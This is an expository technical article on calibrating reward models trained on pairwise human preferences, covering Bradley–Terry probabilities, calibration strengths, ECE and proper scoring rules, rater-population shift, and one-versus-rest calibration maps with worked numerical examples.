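# Calibration of reward models built from many binary preference judgements

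## Reward models, binary judgements and the meaning of calibration

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, which is higher for answers that people would like better. Developers use it to train language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for goals that nobody can write down exactly. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the method into three steps. First, developers train a language model that can follow users' questions. Next, they collect human preferences and train a reward model on them. Finally, they optimise the language model by sampling its answers and scoring each with the reward model. RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT. Today it is one part of a longer training process that also includes imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose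 results a program can check. RLHF mostly shapes style and other preferences that are hard to quantify.

The human data are usually binary judgements, in which a rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. These judgements contain no scores, so turning many of them into scores requires a model of how people choose.

### From comparisons to probabilities

The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each answer a score r and makes the probability of a win depend on the difference between two scores:

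P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose answer A scores 2.0 and answer B scores 1.2. The difference is 0.8, so the formula gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−0.8), or about 0.69, that A beats B. Scores of 12.0 and 11.2 would give the same probability, because only the difference matters. A single score therefore gives a probability only when compared with the score of another answer to the same prompt.

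Training adjusts the scores to make the observed choices as likely as possible. For each pair, the penalty is −log P(chosen beats rejected). If the rater chose A in the example, the penalty is −log 0.69, about 0.37; if the rater chose B, it is −log 0.31, about 1.17. If 100 raters compare the same two answers and 69 choose A, the average penalty is lowest when the model gives A a win probability of exactly 0.69. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes reward-model training as moving win probabilities until they match the human win rates in the data. A pair with only one label shows a winner but no win rate, so the model has to infer the rate from similar pairs, and it can get the rate wrong even when it picks the right winner.

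### Why the probabilities matter as well as the ranking

Doubling both scores in the example, to 4.0 and 2.4, keeps A ahead of B but raises the predicted probability that A is preferred from 0.69 to 0.83. A benchmark that checks only whether the better answer gets the higher score cannot detect this change.

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, proved this for increasing straight-line adjustments and then observed it in data from 1,394 raters who scored answers from 0 to 100. For each rater, Raj fitted a separate line predicting the rater's scores from the model's, and pulled it towards the average line so that raters with few ratings did not get erratic ones. Compared with using one line for everybody, this cut the typical error in predicting a rater's scores by 8.58%. Accuracy on pairs was 0.6834 under both methods.

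The size of the probability matters when someone acts on it, for example by abstaining when it is low. *GLiDE* (2026), which presents a fast model for making decisions, gives the standard rule, which is to accept the model's choice if its probability reaches a threshold and otherwise hand the case to someone else. Coverage is the share of cases the model keeps, and selective risk is the error rate among them. With a threshold of 0.8 and calibrated probabilities, the expected error rate among the kept cases is at most 20%. Without calibration, the threshold does not imply any particular error rate, and the only way to find the rate is to test on fresh labels.

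Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge can be well worth the extra computation. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a leading reward model scored 46.6% on the hard part of the RM-Bench benchmark, worse than guessing, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, acting as judge, scored 78.9%. The paper describes a system that sends uncertain pairs to such a judge, which answers that A is better, that B is better, or that the two tie. The system chooses these pairs by estimating how uncertain the reward model is because it has seen too few similar examples. The preference probability can't isolate this uncertainty, because a value near one half can also mean that people really are split. A stronger judge may help a lot when the model lacks examples, but has little to add when people disagree. The reward model's accuracy fell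 as the estimated uncertainty rose.

The scale of the scores also matters, because common training algorithms use the size of a reward or reward gap, not just the order. If a developer adds a helpfulness score to a safety score and the helpfulness scores happen to be spread twice as widely, helpfulness gets roughly twice the influence, even if no one intended that. Raj notes the same distortion when raters use a scale differently. In one reinforcement-learning run, the uncorrected reward collapsed once the language model had moved some distance from its starting point, but the corrected reward did not. This is the expected result, though it comes from a single experiment.

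A model's uncertainty can also help decide which pairs to label next. Human labels cost money, and the model often learns more from a pair it is unsure about than from one it already gets right at 0.99. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, lists this use along with two others: penalising uncertain rewards during training, and filtering them out. All three work less well if the uncertainty estimates are wrong, because the labelling budget goes to the wrong pairs and the penalties fall on the wrong answers.

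### What the probabilities are probabilities of

"Yes" and "no" labels can describe quite different sets of events, here called classes.

A **verdict** is the outcome of one comparison: A better, tie, or B better. The plain Bradley–Terry model has no tie, so it covers only two of the three. The classes can also be several answers to one prompt, one of which is best. RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, has tasks of this form with four candidate answers. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) turned each reward model's four scores into four probabilities with the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two items. In both settings exactly one class occurs, so the probabilities must sum to one.

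A **criterion** is a yes/no statement about one answer, such as "the answer cites a source", "the answer is under 100 words" or "the answer contains an apology". An answer can meet all, some or none of these criteria, so their probabilities need not sum to one. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, for example, sum to 2.4. Dividing each by 2.4 would assign a probability of 0.375 to an event that happens nine times in ten.

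The confusion is easy to fall into because both kinds of label are stored as columns of zeros and ones, and because engineers often deliberately split a choice among exclusive classes into binary questions. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, describes the two common methods. One-versus-rest uses one question per class, whether the outcome is that class or any other, so four classes need four questions. The pairwise method uses one question per pair of classes, so four classes need six. Separate one-versus-rest models can return 0.6, 0.2 and 0.3 for the three verdicts. These sum to 1.1, so at least one is too high, and somebody has to choose a correction, usually normalisation. The same numbers would need no correction if they were for three criteria.

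### Three strengths of calibration

A model is calibrated when its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. With more than two classes, this can mean at least three things, and a model can be calibrated in one sense but not another.

*Top-class calibration* concerns only the class with the highest probability. If a model is calibrated in this sense, its most probable verdict is correct in 70% of the comparisons where it gives that verdict a probability of 0.7. Overconfidence about A can cancel underconfidence about B, since the two are pooled.

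*Class-wise calibration* considers each class separately. If a model is class-wise calibrated, 20% of the comparisons to which it gives a 0.2 probability of a tie are ties, and the same holds for every other probability and class. Formally, P(Y = k | p(k) = a) = a, where Y is the actual class and p(k) is the probability that the model gives to class k.

*Full calibration* requires that P(Y = k | the forecast is p) = p(k) for every class k, where p is the whole list of probabilities. Under full calibration, among all comparisons with the forecast (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), raters prefer A in 50%, call a tie in 20% and prefer B in 30%.

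Thies and colleagues illustrate the difference between the last two with weather forecasts. One forecast gives sun, rain and snow the probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and another gives (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). Suppose the two forecasts are equally common, and that it rains on 20% of the days with the first and 40% of the days with the second. Then it rains on 30% of all these days, which matches the 0.3 that both forecasts state, even though the first overstates the chance of rain and the second understates it.

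The example works for rain alone. No other forecast shares the figures for sun and snow, so errors in those have nothing to cancel against. It takes only four forecasts to hide the errors in every class. Let each of these be equally common, with the classes in the order A better, tie, B better:

| Forecast | What raters actually decide |
|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 |
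| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 |
| 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 |

When the forecast for A is 0.6, raters prefer A in 70% of one half of the cases and 50% of the other, which averages to 60%. Every other number in the left column also matches the raters' average. The model therefore passes the class-wise test, and the top-class test too because A is always its top class, even though none of the four forecasts matches the raters' actual preference rates.

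This is acceptable for someone who only needs the average rate of ties, but someone who sends likely ties to a second rater will misjudge the third row, where ties occur in 40% of cases against a stated 30%. Lane makes a similar point about safety-critical systems, where the right action may depend on unlikely outcomes as well as the most likely one. Full calibration is also the hardest kind to test, because few cases share an entire list of probabilities.

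When a comparison allows no ties, class-wise and full calibration are the same, because the probability that one response wins determines the probability that the other does. For binary criteria, the natural test is class-wise and checks each criterion separately. A stricter test would check the predicted probabilities of combinations of judgements, and three criteria already have eight possible combinations.

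### Measuring it

A reliability diagram has stated probability on the horizontal axis and observed frequency on the vertical axis. The analyst sorts predictions into bins, often ten, and plots one point per bin. A calibrated model's points lie near the diagonal. When the diagram shows the probability of a particular class, points below the diagonal mean that the model overestimates that probability.

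The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |observed frequency in bin b − mean stated probability in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and N is the total. Suppose one bin holds 60 predictions that average 0.7, and 36 of them come true, a rate of 0.6. A second bin holds 40 predictions that average 0.9, and 34 of them come true, a rate of 0.85. The ECE is (60/100) × 0.1 + (40/100) × 0.05, or 0.08.

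Many preference datasets store the chosen answer in a fixed position, which can distort the expected calibration error (ECE). If every label is 1, the observed frequency is 1 in every bin, however good the forecasts. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), for instance, the preferred item always comes second, every label is 1, and the reliability diagrams cover only half of the probability range. *RewardUQ* avoids this problem by entering each pair twice, once in each order, and reversing the label when the order is swapped. With that correction, the methods it compared on two models had ECEs below 0.1.

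Binning creates its own problems because a tiny change in one prediction can move it to the next bin, and errors within a bin can cancel out. In *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) replace hand-chosen bins with a fitted curve that never decreases, which removes one arbitrary choice. ECE also has a more basic limit that better binning can't remove. If A wins half of all comparisons, a model that always predicts 0.5 has an ECE of zero but is useless.

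ECE and accuracy tend to improve together. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), which sorts answers into bad, normal and good, reports 69.56% accuracy and an ECE of 26.72% for a baseline, compared with 90.90% and 5.18% for the best new model. Thies and colleagues found a strong but imperfect link between the two measures across the models on RewardBench 2. The link was weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. They suggest that a small slip in these areas can ruin an answer that otherwise looks good. Accuracy is a poor substitute for a calibration test in such areas.

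Scoring rules avoid bins by grading each prediction against its outcome. The *Brier score* is the squared error (q − y)², where q is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. *Log loss* is −log of the probability given to the actual outcome. Lower is better for both. A forecast of 0.7 has a Brier score of 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, and a log loss of 0.36 or 1.20. With several classes, the Brier score is the sum or average of the squared errors over the classes.

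Both rules are strictly proper: the true probability, and no other, gives the best expected score. The Brier score shows why in one line. If the event has true probability p and the forecast is q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term on the right is the randomness of the event itself, which no forecast can reduce. The second, as *Generating Probabilities From Numerical Weather Forecasts by Logistic Regression* (2009) notes, is the penalty for stating q when the truth is p, and it is zero only when the two are equal. With p = 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.21, while 0.9 and 0.5 each have an average loss of 0.25, because exaggeration and excessive caution are penalised equally when they miss p by the same amount.

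Some other natural-looking scoring rules are not strictly proper. If an event has probability 0.7, the expected absolute error is 0.42 for a forecast of 0.7 but only 0.30 for a forecast of 1, so absolute error rewards false certainty. The error rate is proper but not strictly so, as Dimitriadis and colleagues point out. It depends only on whether the forecast is above or below 0.5, so forecasts of 0.51 and 0.99 get the same score.

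Bradley–Terry reward models are also trained by minimizing log loss. Training therefore pushes their predictions towards the true probabilities, though limited data and a wrong model of choice can keep them from getting there. The drawback of log loss is that it penalizes confident mistakes severely, and it is infinite when a forecast gives zero probability to something that then happens. In a contest to predict solar flares, one entry had an infinite average log loss even though its Brier score was better than that of a competitor whose log loss was finite. This is a practical worry with human labels, since one careless click can dominate the average.

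Neither score measures calibration alone. Lane gives the standard decomposition: score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty. Reliability is the calibration error, resolution is how well the forecasts separate likely cases from unlikely ones, and uncertainty is a property of the data. A Brier score can therefore fall because calibration improved or only because separation did, which is a good reason to report an ECE alongside it.

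### The assumption of a fixed population

All these measures compare forecasts with existing labels. The usual repair for a miscalibrated model also relies on existing labels. It uses a calibration map, a function fitted on held-out labels that turns raw scores into better probabilities. *WildReward* (2026), which trains a reward model on everyday conversations between users and AI systems, follows the standard procedure. It fits an S-shaped curve to half of a benchmark's test set and measures ECE on the other half. The result carries over to new cases only if their labels come from the same population of prompts, answers and judges, in the same proportions.

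For a photograph of a cat, this is mostly a condition on the photographs, because the label hardly depends on who gives it, but a preference depends on the person as well as the answers being compared. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic write in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that their scores predict how often people will prefer a model's answers if the answers resemble those in the training data and the crowdworkers who labelled the data represent the users well.

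Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, go further and question whether even the same raters judge consistently over time. They write that standard practice treats each label as a noisy sample of one stable preference probability, so more labels bring the estimate closer to the truth. They suppose instead that a rater's judgement depends on a state, such as fatigue or distress, and that the data reflect an average over states. For example, rested raters might prefer A to B 80% of the time and strained raters 50%. If half of the labels come from each state, the win rate is 65%, and a model that predicts 0.65 is perfectly calibrated. If working conditions worsen and four in five labels come from strained raters, the win rate falls to 56%, and the same model's prediction is nine points too high. More labels from the earlier period would not help, because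 they would reflect the old mixture of states. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and have not measured the size of the effect. The arithmetic is the same for any other change in who judges or what the judges want.

A claim that a reward model is calibrated is incomplete unless it specifies whose judgements the model's probabilities match. That calibration may not hold for new labels if the people giving them choose differently from the earlier judges.

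## Calibrating one class at a time when the labels are fixed

Classifiers that sort photographs or news articles into classes are an easier case than reward models, because their labels hardly depend on who supplies them. Each item belongs to exactly one class, such as cat, dog or ship. As long as new items resemble the old ones, any remaining errors come from the method, not from a change of raters.

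The classifier gives each item one probability per class, and these sum to one. The probabilities can be very inaccurate. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) tested neural networks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and found an average top-class ECE of 15.26% for the ResNet family. Engineers usually correct such a network's probabilities without changing the network itself.

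### One map per class

The one-versus-rest procedure, as Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, set it out, goes as follows.

1. Keep back some labelled items that the classifier never trained on. Gupta and Ramdas used 60,000 small photographs from each of two collections, CIFAR-10 (ten classes) and CIFAR-100 (a hundred). They kept 5,000 for calibration and 10,000 for testing.
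2. Pick a class, say cat. Relabel every held-out item 1 if it is a cat and 0 if it is anything else.
3. Pair each new label with the classifier's probability for cat, and ignore its probabilities for the other classes.
4. Fit a calibration map to these pairs. If 80% of the items with a cat probability of 0.9 are cats, the map should turn 0.9 into 0.8.
5. Do the same for every other class, which gives K maps for K classes.
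6. For a new item, put each probability through the map for its class.

Most implementations add normalisation as a seventh step, which Zadrozny and Elkan proposed in 2002.

The assumption in step 3 is harmless only if the other classes' probabilities add no information about whether the label is cat beyond the cat probability itself, that is, if P(Y = k | p) = P(Y = k | p(k)). *Improving Multi-Class Calibration through Normalization-Aware Isotonic Techniques* (Arad and Rosset, 2025) calls this condition category independence. It often fails because raising one class's probability lowers the total for the others.

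### Four calibration maps

**Platt scaling** fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers, α and β:

g(p) = σ(α · log(p / (1 − p)) + β), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

The fit picks the α and β with the lowest log loss on the held-out items. An α below one pulls probabilities towards one half, and β shifts them all up or down. With α = 0.5 and β = 0, a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.75. Some software uses p in the formula instead of log(p / (1 − p)), which can make calibration much less effective. In *CalArena*, a benchmark of nearly 2,000 experiments, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) compared the two versions on 13 yes/no image tasks. Using log(p / (1 − p)) lowered the Brier score by 0.034 on average, while using p lowered it by 0.011.

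**Histogram binning** has no curve. It sorts the held-out items into bins by their probability and replaces each probability with the fraction of positives in its bin:

g(p) = positives in the bin of p / items in the bin of p

If 40 held-out photographs have a cat probability between 0.8 and 0.9, and 28 of them show cats, every new photograph in that range gets a probability of 0.7. The ranges, or bins, can have equal widths or equal numbers of items, and equal numbers avoid nearly empty bins. Gupta and Ramdas proved, without assuming anything about the shape of the data distribution, that this method's expected calibration error is at most √(1/(2n)) if every bin holds at least n items. That bound is 0.1 for 50 items per bin and 0.01 for 5,000.

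**Isotonic regression** assumes only that a higher input should never lead to a lower output. It picks the non-decreasing function g that minimises Σ (y − g(p))² over the held-out items, where y is the 0 or 1 label. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm finds this function. It sorts the items by probability and starts with each item's label as its value. Wherever a value is lower than the one before it, the algorithm merges the two into a group and gives every item in the group the average of the group's labels, repeating until no value is out of order. For example, suppose six photographs, in order of rising cat probability, have the labels 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. The second and third merge at 0.5. The fourth is lower than 0.5, so it joins them and all three get 0.33. The result is 0, 0.33, 0.33, 0.33, 1, 1.

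That result has a weakness at its ends. A new photograph with a low enough cat probability now gets a calibrated probability of exactly 0, and if it does show a cat, its log loss is infinite.

**Temperature scaling** treats the whole list at once. It raises every probability to the power 1/T and normalises:

g(p)(k) = p(k)^(1/T) / Σ p(j)^(1/T)

With T = 2, the list (0.8, 0.15, 0.05) becomes (0.59, 0.26, 0.15). A T above one makes the classifier less confident, and a T below one makes it more confident. T is again fitted with log loss, and because it is the only number to fit, a small held-out set is enough. Temperature scaling never changes the order of the classes. But it treats all classes the same way, so it cannot help a classifier that overstates cats and understates dogs by the same amount.

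Vector scaling is more flexible, giving each class its own multiplier and shift. Matrix scaling also lets the probability of each class affect every other, which requires K² + K adjustable numbers for K classes, or about a million for ImageNet.

### What normalisation changes

Suppose there are three classes. Half of the items have true class probabilities (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and half have (0.2, 0.4, 0.4). The yes/no model for the first class outputs 0.8 for the first half and 0.2 for the second. The models for the other two classes don't distinguish between the halves, so they always output 0.25, the average of 0.1 and 0.4. Each model is calibrated because, among the items that receive a given output, its class occurs at that rate.

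The outputs sum to 1.3 in the first half and 0.7 in the second. Dividing by these sums gives:

| | First class | Second class | Third class |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half: true probability | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| First half: yes/no models | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| First half: after normalisation | 0.615 | 0.192 | 0.192 |
| Second half: true probability | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Second half: yes/no models | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
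| Second half: after normalisation | 0.286 | 0.357 | 0.357 |

Normalisation distorted the first class's probabilities, which had been correct for every item. Someone who accepts the classifier's choice only when its probability is above 0.7 would now send half of all items to a second check unnecessarily.

The probabilities for the other two classes became more accurate. They were 0.15 away from the truth in both halves, and are now 0.09 away in the first half and 0.04 away in the second. Only the first model could detect which half an item is in. The sum of the outputs depends on the half, so dividing by it passes that information on to the other two classes. But these classes are no longer calibrated, because a class with a stated probability of 0.192 occurs only 10% of the time.

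Whether normalisation helped therefore depends on the measure. The class-wise ECE was zero for every class, and rises to 0.135 for the first and 0.068 for each of the others. The Brier score, summed over the three classes, falls from 0.535 to 0.521, which is an improvement. Splitting the score into calibration error, resolution and uncertainty shows why:

| | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
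|---|---|---|---|---|
| First class, before | 0 | 0.090 | 0.250 | 0.160 |
| First class, after | 0.021 | 0.090 | 0.250 | 0.181 |
| Second or third class, before | 0 | 0 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Second or third class, after | 0.005 | 0.023 | 0.188 | 0.170 |

The second and third classes each gain more in resolution than they lose in calibration, and together they outweigh the damage to the first.

Popordanoska, Gruber and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent and Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Proper Calibration Errors*, showed that the average loss of K yes/no models splits in the same way under any proper scoring rule. Class-wise calibration error is therefore the part of the one-versus-rest loss that better calibration could remove. They suggest using this error when the probabilities do not sum to one, as with the yes/no models before normalisation.

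Keeping the first class at 0.8 or 0.2 and splitting the remainder equally between the other two would have given the true probabilities for every item from the same three outputs. Normalisation does not do this because it changes every number by the same proportion, regardless of which were wrong.

### The cost of many classes

As the number of classes grows, each map is fitted to fewer positive examples. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* notes that in a held-out set of 25,000 ImageNet photographs, each class has about 25 positives and 24,975 negatives. The few photographs with a high probability for the class determine the upper part of the map, which matters most. If a bin holds four photographs and three are positive, the map's value there is 0.75, and changing one label would make it 0.5 or 1.

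Separate maps can also change which class has the highest probability. For example, a classifier might give a photograph probabilities of 0.45 for cat and 0.40 for dog. If the cat map turns 0.45 into 0.35 and the dog map turns 0.40 into 0.42, the predicted class changes from cat to dog. The change is an improvement if the classifier overstates the probability of cat, but with 25 positives per class it may well be noise.

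ImageNet shows how far this can go. Berta and colleagues applied the maps to eight networks and compared the results with the uncorrected probabilities, with these average changes:

| Map | Change in Brier score (lower is better) | Change in accuracy, points | Change in top-class ECE, points (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | −0.003 | 0 | −3.2 |
| One-versus-rest isotonic regression | +0.015 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
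| One-versus-rest histogram, equal widths | +0.046 | −2.6 | −0.4 |
| One-versus-rest histogram, equal numbers | +0.651 | −73.7 | −2.8 |

The collapse in the last row comes from the size of the bins. With ten bins of equal size, the top bin for each class holds a tenth of all photographs, but the class itself makes up only a thousandth. Even if every positive lands in the top bin, the fraction of positives there is 0.01. A cat photograph that the network gave 0.99 for cat now gets 0.01, and about the same for every other class whose top bin it falls in. The map removed nearly all the information in the network's predictions, yet the top-class ECE improved almost as much as under temperature scaling.

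Most researchers measure class-wise calibration by averaging the error over the classes, but Popordanoska and colleagues point out that this average shrinks as classes are added if the probabilities sum to one. The gaps between stated probability and frequency, added up over all classes, cannot exceed 2, so the average is at most 0.2 with ten classes and 0.002 with a thousand, however bad the classifier is.

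Gupta and Ramdas's results show this effect. One uncorrected network had an average class-wise ECE of 0.0046 on CIFAR-10 and 0.0022 on CIFAR-100, so it seems about twice as well calibrated on the harder task. Summed over the classes, the errors are 0.046 and 0.22. *Bandwidth Selection in Kernel Density Estimation for Model Calibration* (Zhou, Popordanoska and Blaschko, 2026) defines the class-wise error as a sum, which avoids this problem. An average is still fine for comparing methods on one dataset, but not for comparing datasets with different numbers of classes.

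### Sharing a map, or correcting only the top class

One remedy is to fit a single map for all classes. Every pair of a photograph and a class goes into one list, with a label of 1 if the class is correct. For 25,000 photographs and 1,000 classes, that makes 25 million pairs with 25,000 positives, compared with 25 positives for each separate map. A shared increasing map can give two classes equal scores but cannot reverse their order. Arad and Rosset call the isotonic version flattened isotonic regression, or FIR. FIR assumes that overconfidence is similar in every class, which they consider reasonable when held-out data are scarce. The map is still fitted without accounting for the normalisation that follows it.

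*Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* goes further and drops all but the highest probability. Its method, top-versus-all, reduces the problem to whether the classifier's answer is correct:

1. For each held-out item, note the class with the highest probability, and that probability.
2. Label the item 1 if this class is correct and 0 if it is not.
3. Fit one calibration map to these pairs.
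4. For a new item, keep the classifier's answer and put only its probability through the map.

If the classifier is right 80% of the time, labelling each prediction as correct or incorrect turns 25,000 photographs into 20,000 positives and 5,000 negatives. The predicted class stays the same, so accuracy does too. On ImageNet, this change cut the top-class ECE of histogram binning from 7.49% to 0.55% for the ResNets, and that of isotonic regression from 3.05% to 0.79%. On a larger collection with 10,450 classes, the ECE of histogram binning fell from 7.89% to 0.12% for one network.

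Temperature scaling improved less, from 2.65% to 1.89% for the ResNets. This improvement comes from changing the loss. When the classifier is wrong, ordinary log loss raises the correct class's probability and lowers the wrong answer's only as a side effect, whereas the yes/no version penalises the wrong answer directly. Temperature scaling did not improve at all on text tasks with three classes.

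The method does not calibrate the probabilities of the remaining classes, and its inventors do not expect it to improve class-wise calibration. This does not matter if the only decision is whether to trust the answer, but someone who needs the probability of the second most likely class will need a different method.

Top-class calibration also lets errors about different classes cancel, which Gupta and Ramdas illustrate with two groups of patients of equal size. A model predicts disease 1 with probability 0.6 for every patient in one group, but only 20% of them have it. It predicts disease 2 with probability 0.6 for every patient in the other group, and all of them have it. Overall, 60% of the diagnoses are right, so the model has perfect top-class calibration even though its probabilities are off by 0.4 in both groups. Errors also cancelled in a real network on CIFAR-10. Among answers with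 a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, the average probability and the accuracy were both about 0.545, but accuracy was about 0.2 when the answer was one particular class and 0.9 when it was another.

Their stricter standard, *top-label calibration*, requires the probability to be right for each answer separately. Of all patients told that they have disease 1 with probability 0.6, 60% should have it. To achieve this, they sort the held-out items by the classifier's answer and fit a separate map to each group, which makes data scarce again. On CIFAR-100, 5,000 held-out photographs leave about 50 per answer, or three per bin with 15 bins, and for three items the guarantee of √(1/2n) is 0.41, too loose to be useful. With histogram binning, the separate maps reduced the worst error in any bin from 0.315 to 0.107 for one network on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, they increased the average top-label error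 for all four networks.

### Fitting the map with normalisation in view

All the one-versus-rest methods so far fit their maps first and normalise afterwards. Arad and Rosset propose two ways to avoid this.

The first, normalisation-aware flattened isotonic regression (NA-FIR), uses one shared map g that never decreases, but judges it by the probabilities that come out after normalisation. It looks for the g that minimises

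Σ −log [ g(p(y)) / Σ g(p(j)) ]

where the outer sum runs over the held-out items, the inner one over the classes, and y is the correct class. The outputs of g no longer have to be probabilities, because only their proportions count.

In the example with three classes, this solves the problem completely. The models' outputs take three values, 0.2, 0.25 and 0.8. Ordinary FIR would leave them unchanged, since each already matches its observed frequency, and normalisation would then distort them as usual. NA-FIR can set g(0.2) = 0.5, g(0.25) = 1 and g(0.8) = 8. This gives 8/10, 1/10 and 1/10 for the first half of the items, and 0.5/2.5, 1/2.5 and 1/2.5 for the second, which are the true probabilities. The example is a favourable one, however, and a shared map still doesn't help if the classifier overstates one class and understates another at the same probability.

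NA-FIR is harder to fit than ordinary isotonic regression because there is no simple procedure for finding the best solution. Arad and Rosset start from the step function that pool-adjacent-violators finds, then slightly change the height of one randomly chosen step at a time. They keep changes that improve the fit, and occasionally one that doesn't, so that the search does not get stuck. Calibrating an ImageNet classifier took about 15 minutes.

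Their other method, sorted cumulative isotonic regression (SCIR), works with running totals of the sorted class probabilities. Suppose four classes have probabilities (0.2, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1) and the third class is correct. Sorted from highest to lowest, the probabilities are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the first three running totals are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. A total is labelled 1 if it includes the correct class and 0 otherwise. The correct class ranks second, so the labels are 0, 1 and 1. SCIR fits a map to the totals and labels from all held-out items. The map's output depends on the total and the number of classes it includes, and never decreases as either increases.

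For a new item, the class probabilities are the differences between successive calibrated running totals. If the map turns totals of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 into 0.35, 0.60 and 0.85, the sorted classes get 0.35, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.15. These sum to one without rescaling because the total over all classes is one by definition. However, the order of the classes can change, and a class gets a probability of zero if two successive totals are equal. Arad and Rosset add a tiny amount to every class to prevent exact zeros. SCIR also slows down sharply as classes are added. It took a second on a set of Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops and about two hours on ImageNet.

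### Why the tests disagree

Arad and Rosset compared seven calibration methods and the uncorrected probabilities on 75 classifiers and seven datasets. The table gives the average rank out of eight (1 is best) for one-versus-rest isotonic regression and NA-FIR. The 20 Newsgroups, R52 and Yelp Review datasets contain text, and the others contain photographs.

| Dataset | One-versus-rest isotonic, log loss | One-versus-rest isotonic, class-wise ECE | NA-FIR, log loss | NA-FIR, class-wise ECE |
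|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 7.3 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 7.0 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 4.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 7.6 | 4.2 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| Food-101 | 7.9 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| ImageNet | 8.0 | 4.4 | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| R52 | 8.0 | 4.5 | 1.7 | 3.8 |
| Yelp Review | 5.2 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 4.0 |

One-versus-rest isotonic regression had the worst log loss on five of the seven datasets, worse even than the uncorrected probabilities, and the second worst on CIFAR-10. But it had the best class-wise ECE on 20 Newsgroups and the second best on CIFAR-10 and Yelp Review, with a tie on one of those two. NA-FIR had the best log loss on five datasets. Temperature scaling beat it on Food-101, and matrix scaling beat it on Yelp Review, where each class has plenty of examples.

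The poor log loss most likely comes from the zeros that isotonic maps assign to the lowest scores, which barely affect class-wise ECE. Berta and colleagues' results support this. They also tested Venn–Abers, a variant that fits isotonic regression twice for every new item, once as if its label were 0 and once as if it were 1, and combines the two results so that the output is never exactly 0 or 1. On 832 binary tasks with tabular data, plain isotonic regression raised the log loss by 0.16 on average, while Venn–Abers lowered it by 0.016. The two methods hardly differed on the Brier score, which cannot be infinite.

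Popordanoska and colleagues found the same split when they measured class-wise error in two ways on CIFAR-100. Isotonic regression reduced the error measured by squared differences for all six networks, by 9% to 27%, and did better than temperature scaling on each. But it increased the error measured in the way that corresponds to log loss for five of the six.

Arad and Rosset also calculated a version of class-wise ECE that leaves out probabilities below 1/K, so that thousands of forecasts close to zero cannot hide the errors in the others. On this measure, one-versus-rest isotonic regression kept its first or second place on 20 Newsgroups, CIFAR-10 and Yelp Review, but on ImageNet it fell from the middle of the field to last place with every classifier. Its class-wise calibration is therefore good when there are few classes or many examples, but its respectable class-wise ECE with a thousand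 classes was mostly an artefact of the near-zero forecasts.

Gupta and Ramdas got their best class-wise results by skipping normalisation. For one network on CIFAR-10, the class-wise ECE was 0.0046 without calibration, 0.0050 after histogram binning with normalisation and 0.0028 after histogram binning without it. The unnormalised version was best or tied for best with all four networks on both datasets. These results are consistent with the case for taking normalisation into account, because the example with three classes suggests that normalisation disturbs maps that were calibrated one by one. The guarantee for histogram binning also no longer holds once the outputs are divided by their sum.

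On top-label error, however, the normalised version was the best of all methods in all eight tests. For the same network on CIFAR-100, the error was 0.081 with normalisation and 0.118 for the uncorrected probabilities. The two papers are compatible. Skipping normalisation suits someone who will use each class's probability by itself, for instance to flag every item with at least a 5% chance of belonging to a dangerous class. Someone who has to weigh the classes against each other needs normalised probabilities, because probabilities that add up to 1.3 make every expected loss too high. Log loss over several classes is also unsuitable for evaluating unnormalised outputs, because a model could get a perfect score by giving every class a probability of 1.

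Berta and colleagues used the Brier score as their main measure for a related reason. A map cannot add information to the classifier's list of probabilities, so if the Brier score falls, calibration must have improved. If the map discards information, the score rises. ECE need not rise when information is lost, and in the benchmark harmful maps scored well on it. On the 832 yes/no tasks, histogram binning with equal numbers per bin had the best ECE of 20 entries and the worst Brier score.

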